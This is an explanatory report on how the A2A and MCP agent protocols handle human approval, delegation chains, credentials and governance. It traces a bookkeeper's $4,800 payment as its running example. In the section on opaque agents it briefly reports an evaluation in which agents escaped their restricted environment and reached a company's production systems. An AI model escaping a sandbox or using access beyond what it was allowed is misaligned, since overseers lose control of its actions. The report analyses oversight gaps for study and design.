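The maintainers created this approval step by expanding an existing state. In version 0.2.1 of the A2A specification, from 2025, that state covered extra login credentials for another system, and its description didn't mention human approval. The change is modest evidence that a young protocol can gain oversight features between versions.

Not all software treats the authorization required state as a pause. The documentation for AG2, a framework for building agents, groups it with failure and rejection as "terminal-state errors". A developer who took that label literally could build an assistant that gives up on the payment without asking the bookkeeper.

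Even a correct implementation may not involve her. The specification gives approval before a destructive action as an example but doesn't require it, so the accounting firm's agent decides whether to pause at all. The agent can also message a human directly, but that person might be an employee of the accounting firm. If the request reaches the assistant, the assistant may contact "another human, agent, or service" to resolve it. MCP is stricter because a client that supports elicitation must let the user review her answers before it sends them.

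### A request for permission along a chain

Suppose the accounting firm's agent delegates the transfer to a third agent, run by a payment company. There are now two tasks: task A, between the bookkeeper's assistant and the accounting firm, and task B, between the accounting firm and the payment company. A request for permission can travel back like this:

1. The payment company's agent sees that the bank account is new. It moves task B to authorization required and explains why.
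2. The accounting firm's agent has no authority to approve the new account, so it moves task A to authorization required as well.
3. The assistant shows the request to the bookkeeper.
4. She approves the payment on the payment company's website, which gives a credential directly to the payment company's agent.
5. That agent makes the payment and completes task B, and the accounting firm's agent then completes task A.

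The second step is optional. If the accounting firm's agent treats new accounts as something it can approve itself, the request stops there and never reaches the bookkeeper. A2A lets agents pass a request to a person, but any agent along the way can decide it first.

The request can also lose detail as agents pass it on. The payment company's agent has to explain what it needs, and the accounting firm's agent SHOULD do the same when it forwards the request, but no rule requires it to repeat the original wording. "This bank account is new" could reach the bookkeeper as "Please approve the supplier payment". AGNTCY considers the chain useful because the person at the end knows the original goal and also learns which specific action an agent several steps away wants to take, but this works only if every agent in between passes on the details.

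In the fourth step, the credential bypasses the other two agents, as the specification recommends. Agents can agree to send credentials through the chain instead, but then every agent on the route might be able to read and use them. Some products do put credentials in messages, such as a MuleSoft product for an earlier version of A2A that reads an access token from the message. When credentials must travel this way, the specification recommends tying each one to the agent that asked for it and encrypting any sensitive contents.

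The direct route also has a drawback, because the payment company's agent may resume work as soon as it has the credential, without notifying the assistant. The assistant may not find out that the money has been sent unless it keeps checking the task or subscribes to updates.

A2A defines how to refuse a request less clearly than how to approve one. MCP has a fixed "decline" value, whereas an A2A client refuses by sending an ordinary message, and the specification recommends but does not require that agents accept messages while they wait for authorization. If the bookkeeper writes "hold off until I've phoned the supplier", a model at the accounting firm may have to interpret her message.

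Unlike the current version of MCP, A2A has a standard way to show a supervisor which tasks are waiting. A client can request a list of an agent's tasks in a given state, so the finance director's software could show the payments at the accounting firm that need a decision. The list includes only tasks that the director's login allows her to see, so it would probably include task A but not task B.

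### What the approval covers

When the bookkeeper clicks "approve", she might be authorising one payment of $4,800, any payment to this account, or whatever the accounting firm's agent needs to finish the month's invoices. The March release of A2A doesn't define which. A later working draft, which AGNTCY quotes, states that the protocol does not define "the scope, representation, validity, or revocation semantics" of the decision. She therefore can't learn from A2A how long her approval lasts or how to withdraw it.

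Under the draft, the pause itself doesn't authorise anything, and agents must not assume that a credential from one pause covers later messages in the same task. The draft leaves everything else to the agent's developer, the credential's issuer or an extension to the protocol.

There are good reasons to leave these questions open. Banks and hospitals need different permissions and already have systems for managing them, and A2A generally relies on existing web security in place of its own. But developers are now filling the gap in incompatible ways:

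- a2a-rust, a software library, rejects a request for authorization unless it includes a web address, a login method, a list of permissions and a description.
- APOA, a small independent project, attaches a token to each message, and the receiving agent checks the token's scope, expiry and revocation.
- DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* describes an extension with which an agent can request digitally signed credentials in the middle of a task. The A2A project hosts it as an experiment.
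- AAP, another proposal before the IETF, has its own short-lived permission tokens and a system for spreading the news when someone revokes one.

An agent that uses one of these designs may not be able to process an approval in another. The accounting firm might then need custom code for each payment company, which shared protocols are meant to avoid.

A common extension could solve this without a new version of A2A. An operator lists each extension on the Agent Card, the client names the ones it wants to use in a header, and the extra data travels in a `metadata` field. AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the sender declares the intended skill, action and resource, for example the action "pay" and the resource "invoice 2291". The declaration could only narrow the sender's existing permissions, so a dishonest agent couldn't use it to gain new ones. The receiving agent could then refuse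 work outside the declaration or pause for approval.

Nobody has registered this extension yet. AGNTCY lists two other missing pieces: a standard permission that servers can check, and a link between a company's approval rules and the A2A pause. AGNTCY has an interest in emphasising these gaps because its software would help fill them, but the specification's text supports its reading.

The extension rules give more power to the agent that does the work than to the client that requests it. A payment company can mark an approval extension as required, and its agent MUST then return an error to any client that doesn't support it. If the bookkeeper's assistant requests an approval extension in a version that the accounting firm's agent doesn't support, the agent SHOULD ignore the extension and continue the task without it. To make sure the safeguard applies, the assistant has to read the agent's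 card first and use another agent if the extension isn't listed.

### Private agents and informed approval

The A2A specification's guiding principles are in tension. The protocol is meant for very long tasks and "human-in-the-loop interactions", but also for "opaque execution", in which agents work together without sharing their "internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". The Agentic AI Foundation promotes A2A as a way for agents to delegate tasks "without a human brokering the handoff".

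The accounting firm has good reasons to keep its agent opaque. It may have spent years developing its prompts, tools and fraud checks, and competitors could copy whatever it revealed. The agent's working notes might include other customers' invoices. A fraudster who could read the checks would know how to get past them. Opacity also makes cooperation easier, because the two companies only have to agree on the task, and the accounting firm can replace its model without consulting every customer.

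Opacity means the bookkeeper approves a payment without knowing where the bank details came from. The request looks the same whether the agent took them from the supplier's contract or from a forged email. If the agent never asks for approval, she sees even less. AGNTCY cites an OpenAI evaluation in which agents that had to solve a security benchmark exploited an unknown flaw to escape their restricted environment. They reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looking for anything that would help. AGNTCY doesn't say that these agents used A2A, but a client following such a task through A2A might have seen only the state "working".

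Opacity also makes problems harder to investigate afterwards. The remote agent decides which messages to keep in a task's history, and according to the specification, clients shouldn't rely on messages for critical information. Agents SHOULD keep audit trails for sensitive operations, but A2A gives customers no right to see them. Ghumare adds that one request may pass through an A2A agent, a gateway and several MCP servers, each monitored separately. To trace a payment to a forged invoice, the bookkeeper would need the accounting firm's cooperation and perhaps the payment company's.

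Much of this conflict is avoidable, because a person can approve an action without seeing the reasoning behind it. A homeowner can approve a builder's purchase of a $4,800 boiler without knowing how the builder runs the business, as long as the request gives the price, the model and the seller. At present, an A2A approval request can be a single vague sentence. A2A could instead require a paying agent to state the exact amount, the recipient and the source of the bank details, while its prompts and plans stay private. AGNTCY's declared operations are a step in this direction.

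Better requests still wouldn't stop an agent that pays without asking, so the bookkeeper has to rely on controls outside A2A. Her assistant can ask her before it delegates the invoice, and her company can restrict what the accounting firm's agent can spend. For example, the company could have the bank block any payment to a new account until someone at the company confirms it.

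## How did MCP and A2A spread, and what became of their rivals?

Companies adopted both MCP and A2A quickly. Within six months of MCP's release, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had all announced support for it, even though a competitor had designed it. Both protocols leave most decisions about human approval to the companies that build on them.

### Adoption in 2025

Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024 with software development kits (SDKs), packages of ready-made code that handle the protocol's messages. It also supplied working servers for popular systems such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. Anthropic named the payments company Block as an early adopter, and four makers of coding tools were working on support.

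MCP's breakthrough came on 26 March 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that "people love MCP" and that OpenAI would support it across its products. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025), developers could use it immediately in OpenAI's toolkit for building agents. OpenAI also promised to add it to ChatGPT's desktop app within months. VentureBeat reported that Microsoft announced support at the same time and released an MCP server for Playwright, its browser-automation tool.

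Google launched A2A on 9 April 2025 with more than 50 supporting organisations. It also backed MCP that month. Neowin quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, calling MCP "a good protocol" and announcing support for it in Google's Gemini models. In December, Google extended that support to its own services (Bachman and Berenberg, 2025, *Announcing Model Context Protocol (MCP) support for Google services*).

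Microsoft also chose both protocols. It announced work with Google on A2A in early May 2025, according to CRN's *Microsoft Build 2025* (2025), and on 19 May it announced MCP support across Windows 11, GitHub, Copilot Studio and several other products.

IBM Research launched the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) in March 2025 to power BeeAI, its open-source agent platform, and donated both to the Linux Foundation that month (Blair and Segal, 2025, *ACP Joins Forces with A2A*). A2A, a rival protocol that did much the same job, came out a few weeks later with far more companies behind it. On 29 August the two teams announced that ACP would merge into A2A.

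The merger was closer to a shutdown of ACP. The ACP team began winding down development, and the project's code page, i-am-bee's *Agent Communication Protocol (ACP)*, had become read-only two days earlier. In return, IBM got one of the eight company seats on A2A's steering committee. Developers who had built agents with BeeAI could connect them to A2A through an adapter, so switching took fairly little work. The two protocols had competed for less than five months, which gave ACP little time to gain users.

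By late 2026 Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered both MCP and A2A on their cloud platforms. The Agentic AI Foundation grew from fewer than 40 members in December 2025 to more than 250 by August 2026, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

### What the adoption figures count

MCP's supporters quote SDK downloads more often than any other figure. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2025), reported over 97 million a month in December 2025. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic reported more than 400 million a month and Model Context Protocol reported close to half a billion.

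Every time a computer fetches a copy of the code, it counts as a download, even if there is no new user. Software teams commonly rebuild and test their programs automatically, and each run may fetch every package again. If a firm's tests fetch the SDK 50 times a day, a server that nobody uses adds 1,500 downloads a month. The count can also understate use, because millions of people can rely on a server whose developer downloaded the SDK once. A fourfold increase within a year probably reflects growing use, but nobody can convert it into a number of users or tool calls.

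A2A's adoption is usually measured by the number of supporting organisations. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that this number rose from more than 50 to more than 150 in the first year. Glukhov's *Google A2A Protocol in 2026*, a developer's blog post, explains that such lists can mislead because a company may lend its logo when it has built something, has a prototype, or plans support that never arrives. Working SDKs are better evidence, and built-in support on cloud platforms is better still. Glukhov's main test is whether teams keep using A2A in live systems after their first serious failure. The Linux Foundation says that companies in several industries run A2A in production, but doesn't give the number of deployments or tasks.

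Researchers' independent counts of MCP servers range from about 640 to 67,000. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) gathered listings from registries where anyone can submit a server. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examined projects on six marketplaces and classed more than half as low-value or abandoned.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used search engines that index internet-connected machines to find 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each one an MCP handshake and kept those that gave a valid reply. *Exposed by Design* (2026) searched other sources, including public code repositories and MCP directories, and describes its much smaller total as a conservative lower bound.

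| What the figure counts | Date | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers listed across public registries | mid-2025 | 67,057 | *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* |
| Valid projects on six marketplaces | September 2025 | 8,401 | *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* |
| "Active" public servers | December 2025 | more than 10,000 | Anthropic |
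| Remote servers that answered a handshake | May 2026 | 7,973 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Servers confirmed active in a separate search | July 2026 | about 640 | *Exposed by Design* |
| Servers in Claude's own directory | July 2026 | more than 950 | Anthropic |

The count of 7,973 is the most informative independent figure because every server in it replied. It shows that the servers were available, but it is weak evidence of how much they were used. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the servers that required no login, and most were tests or demonstrations. But their method can't find servers on private company networks or users' own computers, and some of those servers may be heavily used.

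A few companies have published figures that are closer to real use than downloads are, though all of them have reasons to advertise success. Anthropic says that millions of people use the servers in Claude's directory every day. At Uber, which built a gateway to turn its internal services into MCP tools, agents carry out more than 60,000 runs a week, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Honeycomb, which makes software-monitoring tools, reports strong adoption of MCP and says that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service.

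There is less independent evidence about A2A than about MCP. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) checked 36.1 million web domains for public Agent Cards and found 310 valid ones, or about one for every 116,000 domains. The study required the fields of version 1.0, so it may have missed cards in older formats. It also couldn't see agents inside company networks, which Glukhov considers the more realistic near-term use. A card shows only that someone has advertised an agent, and there doesn't seem to be any independent measurement of how many tasks agents exchange over A2A. The evidence therefore supports wide use of MCP and shows wide corporate backing for A2A, but how much A2A is used is unknown.

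### Why companies adopted a competitor's protocol

OpenAI had much to gain from adopting MCP and little to lose. Implementing it once gave the company access to every tool that already had an MCP server. To promote its own protocol, OpenAI would have had to persuade the makers of those tools to write a second connector. MCP is also free to use under an open-source licence, as Dubach points out in *MCP vs A2A in 2026*, and it works with any company's model.

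Each adoption made the next one more attractive. Once ChatGPT supported MCP, a software company could reach both Claude's and ChatGPT's users with one server, so it had more reason to write one. By adopting MCP, Google and Microsoft could then offer their customers more tools. In Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025), Microsoft's Asha Sharma says that MCP took Foundry, the company's platform for building agents, from a small set of tools to thousands in a year. The developer Darren Shepard, quoted in the same post by one of MCP's maintainers, attributes the benefit to coordination more than design: "The value is getting people to agree and do something."

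Neutral governance probably mattered less at first. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft committed to MCP between March and May 2025, months before Anthropic donated it to a foundation in December. Microsoft did gain some influence by joining MCP's steering committee in May (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The prospect of neutral control may also have reassured companies that Anthropic wouldn't change the rules in its own favour.

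A2A had a greater need for a neutral host. Glukhov reports that developers doubted Google's long-term commitment because they remembered products it had abandoned. Google donated the protocol to the Linux Foundation within three months of launch. *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) lists Amazon, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as Google's partners in the new project. A2A probably beat ACP because more large companies backed it. Neutral hosting can't explain the result, since the Linux Foundation hosted both protocols.

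The two protocols did different jobs, which made the decisions easier still. Google could endorse MCP without undercutting A2A. If A2A had also been a way to call tools, Google would have had to choose between its own design and the growing number of MCP servers.

The protocols were also easy to adopt because they had few requirements. Zhou and colleagues note that MCP's first version did not require logins for remote servers. Tadas Antanavicius, another of the project's maintainers, says the community concentrates on "not overcomplicating the specification". A compulsory approval step would have added work for every developer and ruled out some products that run unattended, so it might have slowed the protocol's spread.

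Stricter login rules didn't stop MCP from spreading. The maintainers added detailed rules in March 2025 and tightened them in later versions, and adoption kept growing. However, about 41% of the live servers that Zhou and colleagues found in 2026 still let anyone use their tools without logging in.

### Where companies still compete

Finding unfamiliar agents is one open problem, because A2A has no directory for finding a firm whose web domain an assistant doesn't have. Agent Network Protocol takes a different approach, which *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) describes as decentralised discovery and use of agents across organisations. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposal from November, describes another such network but explains how to translate its records into A2A's Agent Cards, so its designers evidently expect it to coexist with A2A.

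AGNTCY, the agent-identity project, has moved in the same direction. Cisco created it to help agents find and communicate with one another. Cisco's Luca Muscariello now calls A2A the "syntactic layer" of that effort, on which others can build richer ways for agents to interact. Xiong and colleagues also place AGNTCY beside A2A, as a system for discovery, routing and secure messaging.

Payments are less settled. More than 60 organisations support AP2, according to the Linux Foundation, but Jesus and Morrison, in *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?*, list three other designs that a merchant might consider:

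- **x402** lets a website answer an agent's request with a price. The agent pays and then repeats the request. The internet company Cloudflare and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase set up a foundation to promote it.
- **Universal Commerce Protocol** helps agents find and buy products in online shops. It can carry AP2's records of what the user authorised.
- **Agentic Commerce Protocol** also covers finding and buying products. It shares its initials with IBM's ACP but has no connection to it.

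Some of these protocols could work together, as Universal Commerce Protocol and AP2 already do. A shop still has to decide which to support, and the choice matters for oversight because the designs differ in what they record about the buyer's consent.

A contest over how agents use websites has barely begun. Jesus and Morrison describe an April 2026 Cloudflare scan that started from the 200,000 most visited domains. Fewer than 15 sites had either an MCP Server Card, which describes a site's MCP server to visiting agents, or a standard catalogue of the site's programming interfaces. This suggests that few sites had begun to advertise tools to visiting agents. The number using MCP could be higher, because the card was only a draft proposal and a company can run an MCP server without one.

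WebMCP, a proposed browser standard from the Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge teams, would let websites offer tools to agents without a separate server. API Evangelist (2026) explains that a web page could register tools for an agent inside the browser to call. A supplier's billing page could offer a "pay this invoice" tool while the bookkeeper has the page open. She would be looking at the page, so it could be a natural place to ask for her approval, although an agent might also work in a tab she isn't watching.

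MCP may face a more serious challenge from agents that do without it. An agent with command-line access can run existing programs using the same commands a developer would type. It may learn how from an agent skill, a package of instructions for a particular kind of job. Zhou and colleagues read Anthropic's own guidance as shifting local work towards skills and commands while keeping MCP for remote services, such as online accounts.

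This shift could weaken safeguards that depend on MCP. Suppose the payment company also offers a command-line program, and the bookkeeper's assistant pays the $4,800 with a single command. MCP's risk labels and confirmation forms don't apply to that command. The assistant's software could still ask her before running it, but it would have to recognise from the command's text that it moves money.

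### Huawei, WeChat and "dual authorization"

Two of the largest Chinese technology companies have adopted A2A rather than build a separate standard for agents. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that Huawei has made A2A the standard way for Celia, the assistant built into its devices, to connect to agents inside apps on its HarmonyOS operating system. Celia can hand a long job to an app's agent, operate the app's screens through that agent, or ask it for recommendations.

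Tencent is connecting its messaging app WeChat to Celia and to the assistants of other Android phone makers, so users can ask the assistant to send a WeChat message or start a voice or video call. These may be A2A's most important consumer uses because they put the protocol on ordinary people's phones, but the foundation does not say how many people use them.

The foundation says WeChat's connection uses "dual authorization" but doesn't define the term. It might mean that the user gives permission twice, once to the assistant and once to WeChat, but perhaps only when setting up the connection, months before a particular message is sent. Or it might mean that each company's software checks the other's credentials, in which case no one would have to approve individual calls. Both would fit A2A, which doesn't define the scope of an approval. The difference matters a good deal if the assistant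 misunderstands a request and sends a private message to the wrong person.

### A finished contest or separate layers?

Dubach wrote of OpenAI's decision to support MCP, "When your main competitor adopts your protocol, the war is close to over." Later events support this view for connections between agents and tools. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all build on MCP, and no rival protocol for the same job has comparable backing.

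Xiong and colleagues describe the protocols as complementary layers of a stack, and Glukhov calls talk of a "protocol war" lazy analysis. Most large companies support both MCP and A2A, so this view explains the relationship between the two better than a story of winners and losers does. It doesn't fit the whole history, because ACP and A2A competed for the same job and only A2A survived. It also leaves open which payment designs merchants will adopt.

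The boundary between the layers is also less clear than it appears in the diagrams. Glukhov gives the example of an MCP tool called `research_company` that searches, ranks sources and writes a report. It looks like an ordinary tool to the application, but it is effectively an agent. MCP's Tasks extension makes it easier to present an agent as a tool in this way.

The bookkeeper's accounting firm could therefore offer its agent through A2A or as an MCP tool called `settle_invoice`. If it chose MCP and used an elicitation form, her assistant would have to involve her in the answer, which A2A doesn't require. The firm would probably choose based on cost and convenience, and might not notice that its choice also affected her part in the decision.

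## Who decides what goes into the protocols?

Two groups share control of MCP. Member companies of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) decide how it spends its money and which projects it accepts. A small group of engineers, the maintainers, decides what the specification requires. Anyone who wants assistants to get the bookkeeper's approval before sending $4,800 has to persuade the maintainers.

### The foundation and its board

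The Linux Foundation announced the AAIF on 9 December 2025. The announcement, Agentic AI Foundation (2025), names three founding projects: MCP, Block's agent framework goose, and OpenAI's AGENTS.md, a format for giving coding agents instructions about a software project. The Linux Foundation told The Stack, a technology news site, that Block and Anthropic had each wanted a neutral home for their project and decided that one foundation would be stronger than two. OpenAI joined soon afterwards.

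The AAIF is what Anthropic calls a "directed fund", a pool of money for a stated purpose inside the Linux Foundation. MCP has its own legal home in LF Projects, LLC, a company that holds Linux Foundation projects. Under MCP's published governance rules, contributors keep the copyright in their work and normally license it under the open-source Apache licence. A dissatisfied company could therefore copy the specification, change it and publish a rival version, but it would need another name because the Linux Foundation holds the trademarks.

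The eight founding platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Stack reports that each paid $350,000. In return they get seats on the governing board, a say in the budget and the choice of new projects, and full votes on important policies. Gold membership costs $200,000 and lets a company nominate someone for a shared board seat. If all 18 founding gold members paid that fee, they contributed $3.6 million in total, more than the platinum members' $2.8 million, but got much less influence.

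The announcement also names 23 silver members, which makes 49 in all. Another 97 organisations joined in February 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *News*.

A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026, moving from one part of the Linux Foundation to another. The Agentic AI Foundation says its projects are now "governed in the same way and in the same place". A2A and MCP now share a foundation, but their governance arrangements have been quite different. A2A's steering committee had eight company seats when IBM joined it in 2025, whereas MCP reserves no seats for companies.

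### Who controls the MCP specification

MCP's maintainers stayed in charge after the donation. Anthropic said at the time that MCP's governance model "will remain unchanged", and the Linux Foundation told The Stack that each project's maintainers and steering committee make its technical decisions. The AAIF's board has no power to add an approval step to MCP, though it could presumably pay for software that tests approval steps or admit a new project devoted to them.

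MCP's maintainers form a hierarchy. Ordinary maintainers look after one area, such as a software development kit or a working group. Above them, the Core Maintainers steer the specification and can overrule a maintainer by majority vote. Two Lead Maintainers have the final say and can veto any decision. The project calls their role "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a half-joking title used in the open-source world.

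MCP's Lead Maintainers are David Soria Parra, who co-created the protocol at Anthropic, and Den Delimarsky, who works at Anthropic and previously worked at Microsoft. Delimarsky was promoted in April 2026, when Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services became a Core Maintainer (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Nick Cooper of OpenAI is one of the other five Core Maintainers. Maintainers hold their positions as individuals, with no term limit, so they can keep them if they change jobs.

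### How a proposal becomes part of MCP

Suppose the six-person company that makes the bookkeeper's accounting software wants a new rule: an assistant must tell the payment service whether a person approved a call. In July 2025 the company could have started by posting the idea on GitHub, the site where the project keeps its files. The maintainers said they would regularly look through such posts for proposals to sponsor (Model Context Protocol (2025) describes the process). Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* now set out a longer route for what the project calls a Specification Enhancement Proposal, or SEP:

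1. The company checks whether its idea fits the project's roadmap and takes it to the working group that covers the area, either at a meeting or on the chat service Discord.
2. The working group agrees to sponsor the proposal.
3. The company writes the proposal and builds a working prototype. A design document without code isn't enough.
4. Someone files the proposal as a pull request, which is a request to add a change to the project's files. Authors from outside the project's GitHub organisation have to ask a working-group lead or the sponsor to file it for them.
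5. The sponsor, an individual who acts for the working group, puts the proposal on the agenda of the Core Maintainers' fortnightly meeting.
6. The Core Maintainers accept the proposal, reject it or send it back with comments.
7. If they accept it, the author adds the specification text and completes a reference implementation. Once the required tests are in place, the sponsor marks the proposal final.

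The company can publish a draft before it finds a sponsor, but the draft doesn't count as part of the process. After 180 days without a sponsor, the Core Maintainers mark the draft dormant and close it, although the company can revive it later. The current sponsorship rules come from a proposal dated September 2026, so outsiders have worked under them for only a few months.

The maintainers have a reasonable case for being strict. The number of proposals has risen steadily, and each feature added to the specification creates work for the developers of many products. When Cooper and Soria Parra proposed the move to pull requests, they also explained that the old system scattered a proposal's text across GitHub posts and linked documents, which made it hard to review.

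For the accounting company, finding a sponsor is probably the hardest step. According to Model Context Protocol's post on the 2026 roadmap, proposals with a working group's backing and a clear link to the roadmap "are the ones that move", while others wait longer and must meet a higher standard. The four priorities in March 2026 were scalability, communication between agents, the project's own governance, and the needs of large companies. An approval rule might qualify under the fourth if enough large companies wanted it. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) says that the Core Maintainers drew up the next roadmap in August with other maintainers and the working groups. The people who judge proposals therefore also have a large say in which subjects get priority.

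Core Maintainers can sponsor a proposal without approval from a working group. Under the guidelines, this is an exception used mostly for their own ideas. A proposal for an approval rule could therefore move much faster if a Core Maintainer sponsored it.

The testing requirement is especially difficult to meet for approval rules. When a proposal changes how programs visibly behave, someone has to map every MUST and SHOULD in it to an automated check or record why no check exists. A test can easily confirm that an assistant sends a field marked "approved by a person", but it can't confirm from the message that anyone read the dialog. The project could document an exclusion for that part and still adopt the rule, but the most important part of the rule would then go unchecked.

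The guidelines also encourage authors to try an idea as an extension first, where possible. This would let the accounting company test its design on real payments without imposing it on every developer. But it would leave the bookkeeper unprotected whenever her assistant or the payment service didn't support the extension.

### What happened to proposals about approval

In late November 2026 the public index of proposals from Model Context Protocol listed 46, of which 45 were final and one was accepted. None has human approval or oversight in its title. Several nevertheless changed what the bookkeeper sees or when she can answer:

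| Proposal | Status | Effect on approval |
|---|---|---|
| URL mode for elicitation | Final | She can approve a payment on the payment service's own website |
| Default values in elicitation forms | Final | The confirmation box can arrive already ticked |
| Multi round-trip requests | Final | The service can ask her a question without holding a connection open |
| Tasks extension | Final | A payment can wait hours or days for an answer |
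| Deprecation of Roots, Sampling and Logging | Final | The project is phasing out a feature that came with its own recommended review |

Approval steps improved mostly as a side effect of work on security, reliability and scale. This suggests that an oversight feature is more likely to get into a protocol when it also solves an engineering problem.

Five proposals on tool annotations and related features were open in March 2026, and they are the closest thing to a test case. Eight months later, no title in the index mentioned annotations. Some of the five may still be under discussion. The index leaves out rejected and dormant proposals, so it can't show whether the maintainers turn down oversight proposals more often than others.

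### What a small group can do without paying

A university lab or consumer organisation can work on MCP without joining the AAIF. The project awards maintainer roles to individuals for demonstrated expertise, so paying the foundation doesn't secure one. Soria Parra and Novotny describe the formal path from first-time contributor to Core Maintainer.

A small group could most easily start by correcting unclear wording, which doesn't need a SEP. For example, it could suggest a clearer version of the phrase "to the user or model" in the Tasks overview, though it might need a member to file the change. It could also write conformance tests, which anyone can contribute under the guidelines. A good test of how servers handle a refusal could improve many products without changing the rules.

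If no existing group covers human approval, outsiders can propose a new one. According to a July copy of the Model Context Protocol's rules, a new group needs the support of two Core Maintainers or one Lead Maintainer. The lead of a working group must also commit two to three hours a week, which a funded researcher can manage more easily than a volunteer.

A group can avoid the approval process by building something that runs on MCP as it stands. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Notation for the Human-Agent Symphony* (2026) presents the Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP), an open proposal that Arsalan Shahid and colleagues took to one of the foundation's conferences in September.

 

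CHAP keeps a log of what people and agents do on a shared job. With its optional review feature on, a person can approve, reject or override a draft, abstain, or pass the decision to someone else. If the bookkeeper changed a draft payment, the log would record the exact change and her reason. CHAP runs as an ordinary MCP server, so its designers could release it without anyone's permission. But nobody has to use it, and an assistant that called the payment tool directly would leave no trace in the log.

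### "Human in the Loop" at the IETF

Anyone can take part in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) without paying for membership. New work there often begins with a "birds of a feather" session, an open meeting to find out whether enough people want a working group and agree on its task. The group's charter then defines what it may work on.

Early in 2026, human approval looked likely to be part of that work. IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), a January post by one of the organisers, lists "How do we keep humans in the loop?" among its questions for standards. In its example, an agent books a restaurant table, while the user chooses the seating, gives up if no table is free, and confirms any payment. The post also raises the question of whether a standard would wear people out with prompts.

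According to the same post, there is little need to standardise how people communicate with their own agents, because each product does this differently. This seems to conflict with the wish to keep humans in the loop, since an approval is mostly communication between a person and her agent. The two are compatible if the standard covers only what happens after the approval, such as how the restaurant's agent is told that the user agreed to pay.

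*AI Protocols* (Jennings, 2026), presented at a session in Shenzhen on 18 March, proposed a scope of four items: ways for agents to call services, a protocol for sessions between agents, tightly limited access tokens, and "Human in the Loop". The slides don't explain what the last item would contain. The Internet Society describes the session as an effort to coordinate existing initiatives, with no intention of forming a working group.

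The organisers tried to form one in Vienna on 23 July, after a request by Suresh Krishnan, one of Jennings's co-proponents (Krishnan (2026), in *Agent Communication Protocols*). By then their slides, published by the IETF, described the scope as "the agent session + framework". The session protocol would keep track of an exchange as it paused, resumed or switched between text and speech, and the framework would explain how to combine the protocol with other standards.

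Human approval was no longer a separate item. It survived faintly in one of six patterns of use, a long-running job with an "authorization checkpoint". IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record plenty of debate about permissions, but none about when a person should have to approve an action. The chairs asked the room eight questions:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
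|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a working group form with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
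| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

The draft minutes show that attendees wanted a working group but disliked the task proposed for it. More than three times as many people were willing to write or review the standard as were willing to implement it. The polls were not binding, and one of the chairs compiled the minutes from the note-takers' records using an AI agent.

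Several speakers wanted the group to do less, and the vote against the scope was not a call to restore human approval. Brian Trammell asked for the smallest set of features that would make something new possible. Stephen Farrell worried about passing complicated permissions between agents when nobody had shown that it could be done safely, and suggested waiting for others to build a proof of concept.

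A few participants did want more oversight. Altanai Bisht objected that the draft charter ruled out work on how agents behave, and asked for signals that would let applications detect misuse. Naveed Ihsanullah argued that an audit is only worthwhile if it can identify who was responsible for an agent's actions. Login credentials expire, so someone investigating the $4,800 payment a year later would need a longer-lasting record of who owned the agent.

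Even a well-written IETF standard might not reach the bookkeeper. The organisers acknowledged that they could coordinate with MCP and A2A but "cannot direct" them. The presenters came from Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Cisco and Alibaba, none of which was a founding platinum member of the AAIF. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the MCP and A2A communities would rebuild working systems on top of a new IETF protocol. In some sign of cooperation, one presenter reported that "David (from MCP)" had suggested a change to the draft charter.

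The meeting ended with a plan to revise the scope on a mailing list. It is unclear whether the IETF has since chartered the group, or whether a revised charter mentions human approval. The "atp" session at the November meeting in San Francisco is about Authenticated Transfer and is not a successor to this group. Its IETF agenda has no items about AI agents.

Another November session, on auditing, has more to do with oversight. Its IETF agenda lists the agent protocol effort as related work and includes a use case for end users. An audit standard could help the bookkeeper find out how a forged invoice got paid, but only after the payment had been made.

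### The W3C and NIST

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web, has an AI Agent Protocol Community Group. The W3C mailing-list archive *public-agentprotocol@w3.org from November 2025 by thread* (2025) records that its members met in October and November 2025. Community groups are easy to start. In the same archive, someone planning another group on how agents convey meaning to one another was looking for "1 more supporter". This ease suits small organisations, but a community group's documents are not formal W3C standards, and no company has to follow them.

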